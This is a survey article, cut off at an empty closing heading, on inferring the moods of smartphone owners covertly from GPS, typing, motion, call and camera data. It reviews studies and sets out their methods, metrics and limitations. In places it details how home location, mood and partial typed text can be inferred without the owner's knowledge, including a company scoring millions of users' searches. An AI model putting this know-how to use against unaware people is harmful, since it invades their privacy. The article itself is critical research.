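# Covert sensing of mood on personal smartphones: consent, deception and privacy

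## What a phone records and what is meant by mood

Covert sensing of mood on personal smartphones means estimating how a phone's owner feels from data the phone gathers, when the owner does not know about the sensing, or does not know when it happens, what it is for or what others infer from it. The methods come largely from health research, where participants usually know about the sensing. They install an app, agree to the collection of listed kinds of data and answer questions about their feelings for some weeks. But ordinary phones hold the same kinds of data, and the calculations also work without the owner's knowledge.

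Passive sensing collects data from a phone without asking its owner to do anything. Mood inference then estimates a person's mood from data that does not describe mood, such as a record of steps or phone calls.

### Mood, emotion and mood disorder

A mood is a feeling state that lasts hours or days, and an emotion is a short reaction to something. For example, irritability that builds up in an athlete along with fatigue is a mood, while the same athlete's burst of anger at an official's decision is an emotion. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (Lane, 2026) uses this example to show that the two can feel equally intense, so intensity alone cannot separate them.

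The evidence for distinguishing moods from emotions by duration is mixed. Beedie and colleagues, whose work Lane summarises, reviewed more than 100 academic definitions and collected written answers from 106 people on how they told the two apart. From the results, Lane concludes that emotions are brief and follow identifiable events, while moods last longer and have less obvious causes. According to *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood*, a short review of brain-activity research, duration was not a reliable marker in that same study, because its sources described emotions as both shorter and longer than moods. Both accounts support cause as a marker. Duration is still more practical for work with phones, since a phone can log how long a pattern of behaviour lasts but seldom records what caused it.

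A mood disorder is a clinical diagnosis. Phone researchers have concentrated on depression and on bipolar disorder, in which periods of depression typically alternate with mania, a state of extreme highs and raised activity. The World Health Organization's *Depression* distinguishes depression from ordinary changes of mood mainly by its persistence. A depressive episode lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, so a few days of low mood do not qualify, whatever a phone records. An episode may also bring disturbed sleep, changes in appetite, tiredness and hopelessness.

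Published research uses "mood" in both senses. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (Alam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies, all with participants who had a clinician's diagnosis. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that relied on the phone's own sensors. Researchers checked the sensor data against a clinician-confirmed diagnosis in only nine of them.

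### Valence and arousal

Researchers often measure feelings on two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm or sleepy to excited. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) argued that almost any word for a feeling can be placed using these two scales. Psychologists use "affect" to cover both moods and emotions. He asked 36 students to sort 28 words, among them "tense", "gloomy" and "serene", into eight categories, and then to arrange the categories in a circle with opposite feelings facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted, and the most common choice at every position matched his prediction.

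Russell's circle places pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, misery at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and contentment at 315. On a circle of radius one, the cosine of a word's angle gives its valence and the sine gives its arousal. "Excited" came out at 48.6 degrees, giving it a valence of about 0.66 and an arousal of about 0.75. "Happy", at 7.8 degrees, is almost entirely valence (0.99), with an arousal of 0.14. "Depression" here is the everyday word for a feeling low on both scales, not the clinical diagnosis, which has a two-week criterion.

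Some questionnaires use the same circle with the axes turned by 45 degrees. *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains that one axis, called positive affect, then runs from excited to sluggish, while the other, called negative affect, runs from distressed to relaxed. These names are misleading because a contented person is in the middle of the positive-affect axis, so a drop in "positive affect" may reflect lost energy as much as lost pleasure.

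The movement, talk and screen use that a phone records seem to indicate arousal more than valence. Someone pacing the kitchen in distress will leave much the same motion trace as someone pacing it in excitement.

### How researchers learn what people feel

Sensors do not measure feelings, so researchers ask participants to rate their own mood and train a model to predict these ratings, called self-report labels, from the sensor data. When researchers call such a model accurate, they mean that its predictions match what participants reported, even if participants misremembered their mood or were not candid about it.

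One way to get labels is momentary assessment, also called ecological momentary assessment (EMA) or experience sampling, in which short questionnaires arrive on the phone several times a day. A participant might rate on a sliding scale how pleasant and how energetic they feel right now. Because people answer on the spot, they have less to remember. In earlier studies on paper, participants often filled in missed entries afterwards, but a phone logs when each answer began and ended. The method makes covert observation harder, because people who repeatedly rate their mood can guess that someone is studying it.

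The other common source of labels is the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ, a standard set of questions on depressive symptoms. In the full version, the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of nine problems has bothered them over the last two weeks. One item is "Feeling down, depressed or hopeless". "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. The University of Washington's *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* gives 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression.

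*The PHQ-9*, by Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, presents a questionnaire whose nine items are based on the nine criteria for depression in the American diagnostic manual of the time; 6,000 patients in 15 clinics completed it. *The Patient Health Questionnaire-2* (2003), by the same researchers, evaluates a two-item version for busy clinics that covers only low mood and loss of interest or pleasure. The PHQ-8 drops the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, because the people collecting the answers cannot always intervene, according to CamCOPS's *Patient Health Questionnaire 8-item depression scale (PHQ-8)*. Research teams whose participants answer by phone from home are usually in that position.

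The two kinds of label measure different things. A momentary rating covers an hour or so and fits the definition of mood. A PHQ score sums up a fortnight and mixes feelings with sleep, appetite, energy and concentration, so someone can score 5 without having felt down. Of the 65 studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed, 41 used clinical rating scales such as the PHQ-9, some of which a clinician fills in, and 18 used momentary assessment.

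### What the phone can record

Torous, Kiang and colleagues (2016), in *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry*, divided phone data into two kinds. Active data exist only because the participant does something, such as answering a survey. Passive data arise without the participant's direct involvement. The main sources of passive data are these:

- The accelerometer, a motion sensor, shows when a person walks, sits or lies still, and people in a low mood often have less energy to move.
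- GPS shows which places a person visits and how long they stay at home, which may change when someone loses interest in going out.
- Screen unlocks show when a person picks up the phone, and unlocks in the small hours suggest the broken sleep that often accompanies low mood.
- App use shows how a person spends time on the phone, and someone who feels low may scroll for distraction instead of talking to people.
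- Call logs hold the time, length and other party of each call, though not the words, and can reveal withdrawal from company.
- Typing rhythm, meaning the timing of keystrokes and the pauses between them, may slow with tiredness or grow erratic with agitation.
- The microphone picks up how much conversation goes on around the phone and how its owner's voice sounds, and a person in a low mood may talk less and in a flatter tone.
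- The front camera can capture the owner's face during use, and so the expressions that go with passing emotions, from which a longer mood might be pieced together.
- The ambient light sensor, which adjusts the brightness of the screen, shows whether the phone is in the dark, and darkness combined with stillness gives a rough idea of when the owner sleeps.

A phone's microphone can collect either active or passive data. Torous and colleagues count a voice sample as active data because the participant records it on request. An app that detects conversation in the background uses the microphone to collect passive data.

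Evidence for these links is uneven. The studies reviewed by Dumas and colleagues had a median of 52 participants and a median length of eight weeks. Location data have given some of the more consistent results. In two GPS studies, people with higher depression scores visited fewer places and spread their time less evenly among them. In an 11-week study of 33 adults in Bangladesh, those with more depressive symptoms took fewer steps, rested more, stayed at home more and spent longer using the phone lying down. A team in India treated screen activity between midnight and 6 a.m. as a sign of poor sleep in 47 adults with diabetes, and found more of it among those with depression.

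Calls are harder to interpret, because the number of calls alone is not enough to tell which way a person's mood has changed. Researchers in China linked depression to fewer incoming calls and more frequent use of social media, and four other studies found that people with more depressive symptoms called, texted or used their phones less. But a South Korean study of 24 adolescents found that those with depression received more calls than the others. People with bipolar disorder also received more calls when their depressive symptoms were severe, but answered and made fewer.

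Dumas and colleagues describe a laboratory session in which 11 adults typed about a stressful and a relaxing memory on an iPhone with a modified keyboard. Differences in how hard they pressed were associated with differences in the stress they reported. This result concerns pressure and short-term stress rather than typing rhythm and mood. None of the 27 studies of depression and bipolar disorder that the review tabulates used the camera. Detecting mood with a camera may be difficult, since *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood* describes emotion as visible mostly in the face, and mood as hidden from others or expressed in posture.

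All of these findings are associations. A phone records the same quiet week whether a person stays at home because of low mood, influenza or a deadline. The patterns also do not point to one condition. Dumas and colleagues found such similar results for anxiety and depression that the two may be hard to tell apart. In response, researchers combine many sources and compute summary measures from the raw data, such as the number of places visited in a day.

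### Where the field came from

Researchers were asking people about their feelings in daily life before smartphones existed. Suzanne Prescott developed one method, experience sampling, as a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, with help from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, and they published early studies in 1977 and 1981. Passive sensing came from computer science. In October 2011 the MIT Media Lab released Funf, a software framework for logging a phone's sensors. Members of the Funf team founded Behavio, a company to profile and predict behaviour, and its team joined Google in April 2013.

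Later work often refers back to StudentLife, a study published in 2014 by a group under Andrew Campbell at Dartmouth College. Its app ran for a ten-week term on the phones of 48 students in a single class. The app collected data from the accelerometer, microphone, light sensor, GPS and Bluetooth, and the students also answered questionnaires, including the PHQ-9. According to a summary by Dumas and colleagues, students began the term with low stress, frequent conversation and healthy sleep. As the workload grew, stress rose, and positive affect, sleep, conversation and activity all declined. The sensor data and the students' own reports changed together. Because the students all followed the same academic calendar, this shared trend cannot show how well the data would identify one unhappy student in an ordinary week.

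Two years later, Torous and colleagues gave the approach its medical name, digital phenotyping. They defined it as the "moment-by-moment quantification of the individual-level human phenotype" in everyday settings, using data from smartphones and other personal devices. A phenotype is the set of a person's observable characteristics. Usage has varied since. Alam and colleagues do not count momentary assessment on its own as digital phenotyping, and according to *Digital health data-driven approaches to understand human behavior*, some researchers reserve the term for passive data. Critics have also objected that the name misleads participants.

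The 2016 paper introduced both a term and a research platform, Beiwe. Participants installed an app but could not choose any of the sampling settings, which the investigators set in advance for each study. They could see a simple graph of their survey answers from the previous week. They got no feedback from the passive data, because Torous and colleagues wanted to avoid changing the behaviour they were measuring.

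## How sensor data becomes an estimate of mood

After researchers fix the sampling settings in a platform such as Beiwe, an app collects data in the background. The researchers then clean the data, condense them into summary measures called features, and pair the features with participants' own mood ratings. They use these pairs to train a model that outputs either a class, such as "low mood", or a score. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026), a study of adults around St. Louis, Missouri, gives nearly every setting used at each of these steps.

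### Collecting and cleaning the data

Zhu's participants installed AWARE, an open-source app for passive sensing. It recorded the phone's coordinates every three minutes and logged each call and screen change as it happened. A second app sent five mood questionnaires a day for 14 days.

Sampling rates depend on what a sensor measures. *Nation-wide Mood* (Sasaki, Kawane and colleagues, 2021) describes an iPhone app built by researchers at Keio University and the web company Yahoo Japan. The app read the accelerometer and the gyroscope, which measures rotation, ten times a second, and the location once every three minutes. A hand movement lasts a fraction of a second, but a location reading every few minutes is enough to tell home from work. Behapp, the app used in *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*, records location at least every ten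 minutes, and more often while the person is moving. It also logs when the owner opens and closes each app, but stores no content from messages, calls or searches. The owner opens Behapp only to set it up or restart it.

The resulting data are incomplete. In *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had 40 adults carry a phone with a sensing app for two weeks. Twelve were excluded from the analysis because more than half of their data was missing. Some had not charged their phones, some had no network for long periods, and an early version of the app had trouble reaching the server. The team had usable location data from 18 people. Zhu and colleagues left out Bluetooth data because 103 of their 179 original participants had none.

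Researchers can drop people with large gaps in their data or fill the gaps with estimates, and Zhu and colleagues did both. They excluded 46 participants who had answered fewer than 40 questionnaires, which left 133. For the rest, they used software to predict each missing sensor value from the other features. They left the mood ratings out of this step, because using them would have given the model information about the moods it was meant to predict. They also capped extreme values at the 99th percentile.

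Once a gap is filled, the model treats it like any other observation. This matters because the gaps may not be random. Someone who feels too low to charge a phone for two days leaves a gap when the data would be most informative, and an estimate drawn from more typical days would hide the low mood. Dumas and colleagues found that studies often give few details about sampling rates and missing data, so readers cannot always tell how much of a feature was measured rather than filled in.

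Cleaning the data also removes events that the phone's owner did not cause. An incoming message lights up the screen, so Saeb and colleagues ignored any time the screen was on for less than 30 seconds. Their count of phone use may therefore miss quick glances at the time.

### From readings to features

A phone that records its location every three minutes produces 6,720 pairs of coordinates in two weeks. With a hundred or so participants, few models can learn much from these directly, so researchers calculate features over a fixed stretch of time, called a window. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) used windows of ten minutes, and the Yahoo Japan team used three hours. Zhu and colleagues calculated every feature six times, over the 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours before each questionnaire. They expected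 calls to matter most over short windows and movement over long ones, since an hour's movement may depend on chance events such as the weather, while two days of it show a routine. They found no window length reliably better than another.

Location coordinates first have to be grouped into places. Saeb and colleagues calculated the speed between readings and kept only readings below 1 km/h, when the person was staying somewhere. A clustering algorithm then grouped nearby points into places, adding groups until no point was more than 500 metres from the centre of its group. Participants had between one and nine places, and about four on average.

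The software can infer where a person lives without asking. Saeb and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, took home to be the place where the phone spent most time between midnight and 6 a.m. This rule fails for people who work nights, though Saeb and colleagues note that their sample included none. Zhu and colleagues also looked up the other places in OpenStreetMap, a free online map, to identify shops and leisure venues.

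From there, simple arithmetic gives the features, which include share of time at home, number of places visited, distance travelled, number of screen unlocks and length of calls. Circadian movement, one of Saeb's features, measures how closely a person's movements repeat every 24 hours. It is high for someone who leaves for work and returns at the same times each day. The models have changed a good deal since 2015, but most of Saeb's location features reappear in Zhu's study eleven years later.

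### Labels, training and output

Next, researchers match each set of features to a self-report label. Kalpande and colleagues used DiversityOne, a dataset in which college students in eight countries received a mood prompt about every half hour for four weeks. The researchers paired each answer with sensor data from the five minutes before and after it, so some of the recorded phone use may come from answering the prompt. Saeb and colleagues had a single PHQ-9 score per person, collected on the first day. That score covers the previous two weeks, while the phones recorded the following two.

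People rarely report very bad moods, so models have few examples of them to learn from. Kalpande and colleagues used Danish and Chinese data in which fewer than 100 answers fell in the most negative of five levels, compared with thousands in the positive levels. They merged the five levels into positive, neutral and negative, which makes training more stable but leaves the model unable to distinguish a slightly bad mood from a very bad one.

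Training means adjusting the numbers in a formula until its output comes as close as possible to the labels. Saeb and colleagues used two of the simplest formulas. To estimate a PHQ-9 score, they multiplied each feature F by a weight and added the results:

score = a₀ + a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + aₙFₙ

To classify people, they put a sum of the same form through the logistic function, g(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result estimates the probability that the person has depressive symptoms, defined as a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more. If that probability is above 0.5, they count the person as having symptoms.

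Other models are more flexible. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Zhu and colleagues used a transformer, a kind of neural network that can weigh events at different points in a sequence. It took in up to 16 past questionnaires with the matching sensor data, about three days' worth, and estimated the next four ratings. *OAK-Mind* (2026) and *PULSE* (2026) describe systems in which language models interpret the sensor data. The OAK-Mind system uses no training on labelled examples, and the PULSE system is for cancer survivors.

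Researchers then test the model on data they held back from training. Zhu and colleagues held back each person's last four questionnaires, roughly one day's worth, so their test measures how well the model predicts the next day's mood for someone it already has two weeks of data on. Leave-subject-out testing is harder because it tests the model only on people whose data it was not trained on.

The choice between a class and a score is partly a matter of taste. Zhu and colleagues prefer a score because intensity matters. Strong anger may lead to violence, while weak anger leads to a curse or to nothing. A class is easier to act on, but it depends on a cutoff. Saeb's rule puts a person scoring 4 and a person scoring 5 in different classes, although their scores differ by only one step on one answer.

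### A worked example: location entropy

Location entropy measures how evenly a person divides their time among places. If pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i, the entropy H is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the places visited. A person who never leaves home has an entropy of 0. The maximum for N places is ln N, which a person reaches by spending equal time at each.

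Take a week in which someone spends 80% of their time at home, 15% at work and 5% at the shop:

H = −(0.80 ln 0.80 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.179 + 0.285 + 0.150 ≈ 0.61

The next week they spend 95% of the time at home and 5% elsewhere:

H = −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.049 + 0.150 ≈ 0.20

The 5% share adds 0.150 in both weeks, so the whole drop comes from the 25 hours spent at home instead of at work.

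| Feature | Ordinary week | Week mostly at home |
|---|---|---|
| Time at home | 80% | 95% |
| Places visited | 3 | 2 |
| Location entropy | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.56 | 0.29 |

Normalised entropy is H divided by ln N. It lies between 0 and 1, so it can be used to compare people who visit different numbers of places.

Suppose training has produced a model that uses only entropy, H, and estimates the probability of low mood as g(1.5 − 4H), where 1.5 and 4 are invented for illustration. For the ordinary week, the estimate is g(−0.94), or about 0.28, so the model outputs "not low". For the week at home, it is g(0.70), or about 0.67, so the model outputs "low". The output changes to "low" when H falls below 0.375, but the model has no information about why H fell.

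Saeb and colleagues (2015) found that people with higher depression scores tended to divide their time less evenly among the places they visited. Among the 18 people whose location data they could use, normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly that time is divided, had a correlation of −0.58 with scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016) reports correlations between −0.43 and −0.46 for several location features, including entropy, in ten weeks of data from 48 students. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment*, a systematic review, lists further studies that agree and two that found no significant link.

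These studies mostly compare people with one another, whereas the example compares one person's week with their previous week. There is less evidence about changes within a person. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes a study in which patients had lower location entropy when depressed than when their mood was stable. In Zhu's sample, which was not selected for any illness, people reported slightly more positive affect after more varied movement. The effect was tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.04 to 0.06, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly.

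Plenty of innocent causes would produce the same fall from 0.61 to 0.20:

- The person has flu and stays in bed.
- The person has taken a week's holiday at home, and may be enjoying it.
- Snow or heavy rain keeps everyone indoors.
- The office has closed for repairs and the person is working from the kitchen table.
- The person has gone to work as usual and left the phone at home.

Long-term health conditions can also distort a model's estimate of mood. Saeb and colleagues warn that a chronic illness could both cause depressive symptoms and change how a person moves around. Dumas and colleagues describe a study of people with spinal cord injuries in which those who visited fewer places were more depressed, though their injuries presumably limited where they could go.

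Adding features helps less than one might expect. In the example, time at home, the number of places and entropy all changed together because they describe the same event. Saeb and colleagues found strong correlations among such features in real data. Other kinds of data can rule out particular explanations. The Yahoo Japan team included 50 weather measures in its model, such as temperature and humidity, so that it could in principle account for a week of rain, but no phone sensor would detect the office repairs.

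The model can just as easily make the opposite error. A person who feels wretched but still goes to work and does the shopping has an entropy of 0.61, and the model outputs "not low".

### Population models, personal models and mixtures

A weekly location entropy of 0.20 is normal for someone who always works from home. Whether a model can account for this depends on whose data it was trained on.

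A population model learns from many people and applies the same formula to everyone, so it can estimate a new person's mood without any ratings from them. A personal model learns only from one person's data. It can pick up that person's particular habits, but it needs their mood ratings first, usually over several weeks, and it has far fewer examples to learn from.

Most recent systems combine data from all users with information about the individual. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models for Mental Health Forecasting* (2026) trains on everyone's data and adds each user's identity. A simple model receives the user's ID as an extra column, a neural network learns a short list of numbers that represents each user's habits, and a language model receives the ID in its prompt. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) studied people who intend to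 put down their phone but don't. Its combined model used everyone's data but gave ten times the weight to observations from the person it was making predictions for. It made its first predictions after one week and updated them daily. This model was the best at predicting what people did, but a purely personal model was better at predicting what they intended.

Models can also be trained for groups, rather than for one person or for everybody. Kalpande and colleagues trained separate models for six countries using federated learning, in which each country keeps its own data and shares only adjustments to the model. They argue that climate and transport affect how much people walk, and that culture may affect how people rate their own mood, so the same behaviour can go with different mood ratings in Denmark and India.

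Zhu and colleagues gave their model each participant's average rating and the usual spread around it. They compare this to the way people can tell that a stranger is angry but usually need to know someone to judge how angry they are. A person's average was a strong predictor even without sensor data. The apparent accuracy of a personal model may therefore come partly from information about how that person usually answers.

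A personal model needs the person's own mood ratings, and asking for them reveals the study. Anyone who wants to estimate mood without the phone owner's knowledge must therefore use a population model or find a substitute for the ratings.

Sasaki and colleagues show how a company can use a small number of mood ratings to generate many more. They recruited 460 people, kept usable data from 338, and trained a sensor model on those participants' ratings and phone data. The model then estimated their moods for the three-hour periods in which they had not answered. Using both the reported and the estimated moods as labels, the team trained a second model only on the words people typed into Yahoo Japan's search engine. In that model, "I want to die", "headache" and "credit card" counted towards a negative mood, and the name of a celebrity blog site counted towards a positive one.

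The team then ran the search model on the queries of about 11 million registered users, nearly all of whom had not taken part in the study. It calculated scores every three hours and averaged them into one figure for the whole country. The average fell from Sunday to Monday in all 46 weeks analysed, which suggests that it reflected something real about the working week. But the published national average is weak evidence that any one user's score was right. The search model also treated the sensor model's estimates, including any mistakes, as if they were participants' own answers.

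### Typing and motion

Researchers took an early interest in typing because people type so much and a phone can record the rhythm separately from the words. A phone can log when a finger touches and leaves the screen, where it lands, how many corrections the user makes and, on some devices, how hard the finger presses and how large an area it covers. Earlier work had linked negative emotions to slower typing and more errors.

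TapSense is an Android keyboard that replaces the phone's usual one. Ghosh, Ganguly and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Smartphone Typing as an Indicator of User Emotion*, designed it to record the time of each tap, the app in use and any characters that are not letters or digits. It does not store the letters and digits, so the text itself is lost. For each typing session, meaning a stretch of typing in one app, the team calculated these features:

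- the average time between taps
- a refined version of that average, which leaves out the fifth of the gaps least typical of the session
- the share of taps that were backspace or delete
- the share that were special characters
- the length of the session in time
- the length of the text

The refined average deals with carry-over between moods. If a person reports being stressed and, soon afterwards, relaxed, some of the stressed rhythm may persist into the later session and make the two moods harder to tell apart.

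Participants chose a label from a pop-up that appeared when they left an app after enough typing, at most once every half hour. The choices were happy, sad, stressed and relaxed, one from each quarter of Russell's circle, and all are closer to emotions than to moods. The default answer was "No Response", so that busy participants would not tap a state at random. Thirty graduate students took part for three weeks, and 22 of them, 20 men and two women, gave enough answers. After the team removed unanswered, very short and late-labelled sessions, 2,705 of 3,976 remained. Participants had labelled 52% of these relaxed and 9% sad.

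Ghosh and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each person and report an average AUC of 0.73. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen example of a state above a randomly chosen example of something else, so guessing gives 0.5. Typing speed was the most informative feature. Because some states had too few examples, the team added artificial ones resembling the real ones, about 9% of the total, and calculated the 0.73 on the enlarged data. On the original data, the average was 0.65.

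A population model was also tested on each participant after being trained on the others. Its average was nearly as high, at 0.71, but it scored below 0.60 for 42% of participants. The same typing rhythm is evidently associated with different moods in different people.

Ghosh, Mitra and De (2020), in *EmoKey*, developed the idea into a tool for monitoring mental health. The counts of typing events, sessions and participants are identical to those in the TapSense paper, so the two seem to use the same data. EmoKey adds one feature, the person's previous answer, because feelings persist. With it, the average AUC rose to 0.78. After the training period, participants no longer answer questions, so the software uses its own last estimate instead. One wrong estimate can then push the next one in the same direction. EmoKey trains its model on the phone but uploads the estimated states and their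 times to a central store, where an administrator can look up any participant by date.

A larger study from ETH Zurich, *Affective State Prediction from Smartphone Touch and Sensor Data in the Wild* (Wampfler, Klingler and colleagues, 2022), followed 82 people, mostly students, for about ten weeks and collected 30,083 self-reports. Participants rated valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control) on five-point emoji scales, and the researchers merged the five points into low, medium and high. Participants used a special keyboard that did not record while they typed passwords, names or addresses, and that had a button for pausing the recording.

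Wampfler and colleagues turned typing data into images, each a grid of 38 by 38 squares with one row and one column for each key. Each square stands for a pair of keys, such as E followed by N, and its value shows how quickly the person moved between them. They measured this in three ways: from releasing the first key to pressing the second, from press to press, and from pressing the first key to releasing the second. Each grid covers the 80 keystrokes before a self-report. The team subtracted the person's usual grid to show how their typing differed from their normal rhythm, then gave the result to a type of neural network designed to recognise images.

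This method only partly protects the text. Wampfler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who holds a grid can partly reconstruct the typed text, because the grid shows which pairs of keys the person used. A full reconstruction is difficult because the grid does not record the order of the pairs.

The team built similar pictures from the accelerometer and gyroscope, using the 30 seconds before each report. These show how often the phone moved and turned with a given strength, and contain no information about keys. Motion alone did about as well as typing. The AUC was 0.79 with motion and 0.82 with typing for valence, 0.83 and 0.81 for arousal, and 0.81 and 0.82 for dominance. They tested each participant with a model trained only on the others.

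This result matters for covert sensing because an app that needs only motion data does not have to replace the keyboard. But participants could self-report only after typing at least 80 characters, so the motion data always came from sessions that included typing. The phone's small movements may largely have reflected that typing, and the study does not show how well the model would work while the owner watches a video. The AUC also makes the valence model look somewhat better than it is. Using motion data alone, the model picked the right one of three classes 63% of the time, while always answering "high" would have been right 62% of the time.

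Adjusting the model with a participant's first 40 to 60 self-reports raised the AUC for valence by 0.07, with smaller gains for arousal and dominance. Participants sent five or six reports a day on average, so collecting that many took one to two weeks of cooperation.

### Faces and pupils

A phone's front camera allows a more direct approach, but it captures the face only while the owner is looking at the screen. The 2024 work described here came from Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey and followed MoodCapture, a system for detecting depression from front-camera photographs.

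*MoodCam* (Islam, Zhang and Bae, 2024) starts a ten-second burst of photographs when the owner unlocks the phone or opens one of a set of chosen apps, such as social media. It reduces each image to 151 numbers. Of these, 133 are landmarks, which are points that software locates on the face, for example at the corners of the eyes and along the jaw. Twelve more are the strengths of action units, which are standard codes for the movement of particular facial muscles, such as those that raise the inner eyebrows or tighten the lips. The rest give the probability that the person is smiling, the probability that each eye is open, and the direction the head is turned.

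The positions of facial landmarks shift when the phone moves closer or further away. The team therefore drew triangles between the centre of the nose and the other landmarks and used their angles, which do not depend on the size of the face in the picture. They similarly measured how open each eye was by dividing its height by its width.

Over four weeks, 25 people produced 15,995 bursts and rated their valence and arousal up to three times a day, on scales from −4 to 4. The team labelled each burst with the rating the person gave within the following half hour. They counted ratings below 0 as low and ratings of 0 or above as high, so a neutral answer counted as a good mood. They trained only a population model, tested it on people whose data had not been used in training, and found AUCs of 0.64 for valence and 0.63 for arousal. These results are better than guessing, but far from a reliable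 reading of one person. One volunteer withdrew after two days because heavy social media use kept triggering the camera and draining the battery.

*MoodPupilar* (Islam, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same volunteers and bursts of photographs to study pupils. Pupils widen with emotional and mental effort, and laboratory studies have linked long-lasting widening to depression. The researchers cropped the eyes from the photographs and estimated the ratio of the pupil's size to that of the iris, the coloured ring around it. This ratio stays about the same as the face moves away, because the pupil and the iris shrink together in the picture.

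The software produced an estimate for only 8,299 of the 15,995 bursts of photographs, and 6,657 of those estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.7, the range that earlier research considers possible. The team divided each day into four six-hour blocks and calculated the average, the extremes and other simple statistics for each, which made 48 features a day. Each person had about a dozen estimates a day before the range check, so some blocks were bound to be empty, and the team filled the gaps with that day's average.

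The model estimated whether a day's average valence and arousal were low or high. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of low days and the share of high days it classified correctly, was 0.63 for valence and 0.56 for arousal, where guessing gives 0.5. Pupils also respond strongly to light, and the brightness of a room or screen changes many times a day for reasons unrelated to mood. Mild exercise widens them too, so someone who unlocks the phone after climbing the stairs may have pupils as wide as those of someone who is upset.

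## How accurate the estimates are

TapSense's average AUC of 0.73 and MoodPupilar's balanced accuracy of 0.63 do not show which system works better, because the two teams used different measures, asked participants different questions and collected the answers over different periods. The way researchers test a model can also change its result considerably, even with the same model and sensors.

### What the measures mean

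Plain accuracy is the share of a model's estimates that match the self-report labels. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. TapSense participants labelled 9% of their typing sessions "sad", so a program that never output "sad" would have been right about whether a session was sad 91% of the time.

Researchers can avoid this by looking at the two groups of cases separately. Sensitivity is the share of low-mood cases that the model classifies as low. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that it classifies as not low. Balanced accuracy is their average:

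balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Suppose a person reports low mood on 20 days out of 200. A model correctly labels 12 of those days "low" and 144 of the other 180 "not low". Its sensitivity is 12/20, or 0.60, and its specificity is 144/180, or 0.80, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.70. Its plain accuracy is 156/200, or 78%. A program that outputs "not low" every day would have a higher plain accuracy, 90%, but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing.

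Balanced accuracy can hide a high rate of false alarms. A figure of 0.70 can come from a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.45, which means a false alarm on more than half of ordinary days. Readers therefore need both rates, but many papers leave them out. Maatoug, Oudin and colleagues (2022), in *Digital phenotype of mood disorders*, tabulated 31 studies that each relied on one kind of data, such as phone use, heart rate or voice. Only eight entries include both sensitivity and specificity. None of the six entries on phone and internet use includes either, although three of them list accuracies between 76% and 91%.

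### Testing on people the model already knows

Accuracy tends to be higher when the training and test data include the same people. In an invented example, ten of 20 people report low mood every day, the other ten never do, and phone use has no connection with mood. Researchers shuffle all the recorded days, train a model on 80% of them and test it on the rest, so each person's days appear in both sets.

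A model can score close to 100% when its training and test data come from the same people. Habits such as catching the same train at 7:10 each morning or playing a game until 2 a.m. are enough to tell 20 participants apart. The model learns which habits belong to the people who report low mood, and it finds the same habits in the test data. In leave-subject-out testing, researchers train the model on 19 people and test it on the twentieth, and it can do no better than guessing.

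Neighbouring records cause a smaller version of the same problem. A person's mood and surroundings at 3 p.m. usually resemble those at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m., so a model trained on those hours can easily estimate the mood at 3 p.m.

Zhu's test uses the last day or so of data from each person the model was trained on, which is fair for an app that already has two weeks of its owner's ratings. In covert sensing, the owner has usually supplied no ratings, so the relevant accuracy figure comes from leave-subject-out testing, which uses people the model was not trained on.

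Some of the highest published accuracies call for caution. *DeepMood* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) used data from a pilot study of bipolar disorder and reported 90.31% accuracy in predicting depression scores from single typing sessions, most of them shorter than a minute. That figure is the share of sessions predicted correctly, and one person may produce dozens of sessions in a day. If the same people appear in the training and test data, a model could also do well partly by identifying the typist, because typing rhythm varies so much between people.

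Maatoug and colleagues describe another study, of 629 people, in which the best model reached an accuracy of 92.51% for depression. Depression was linked to how irregularly people used their screens, but had no usable link with the other measures of screen, app and internet use. The model may have found a real combination of features that are weak predictors individually, but it may also have learned to recognise the participants. A leave-subject-out test is the way to find out.

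### Population and personal models compared

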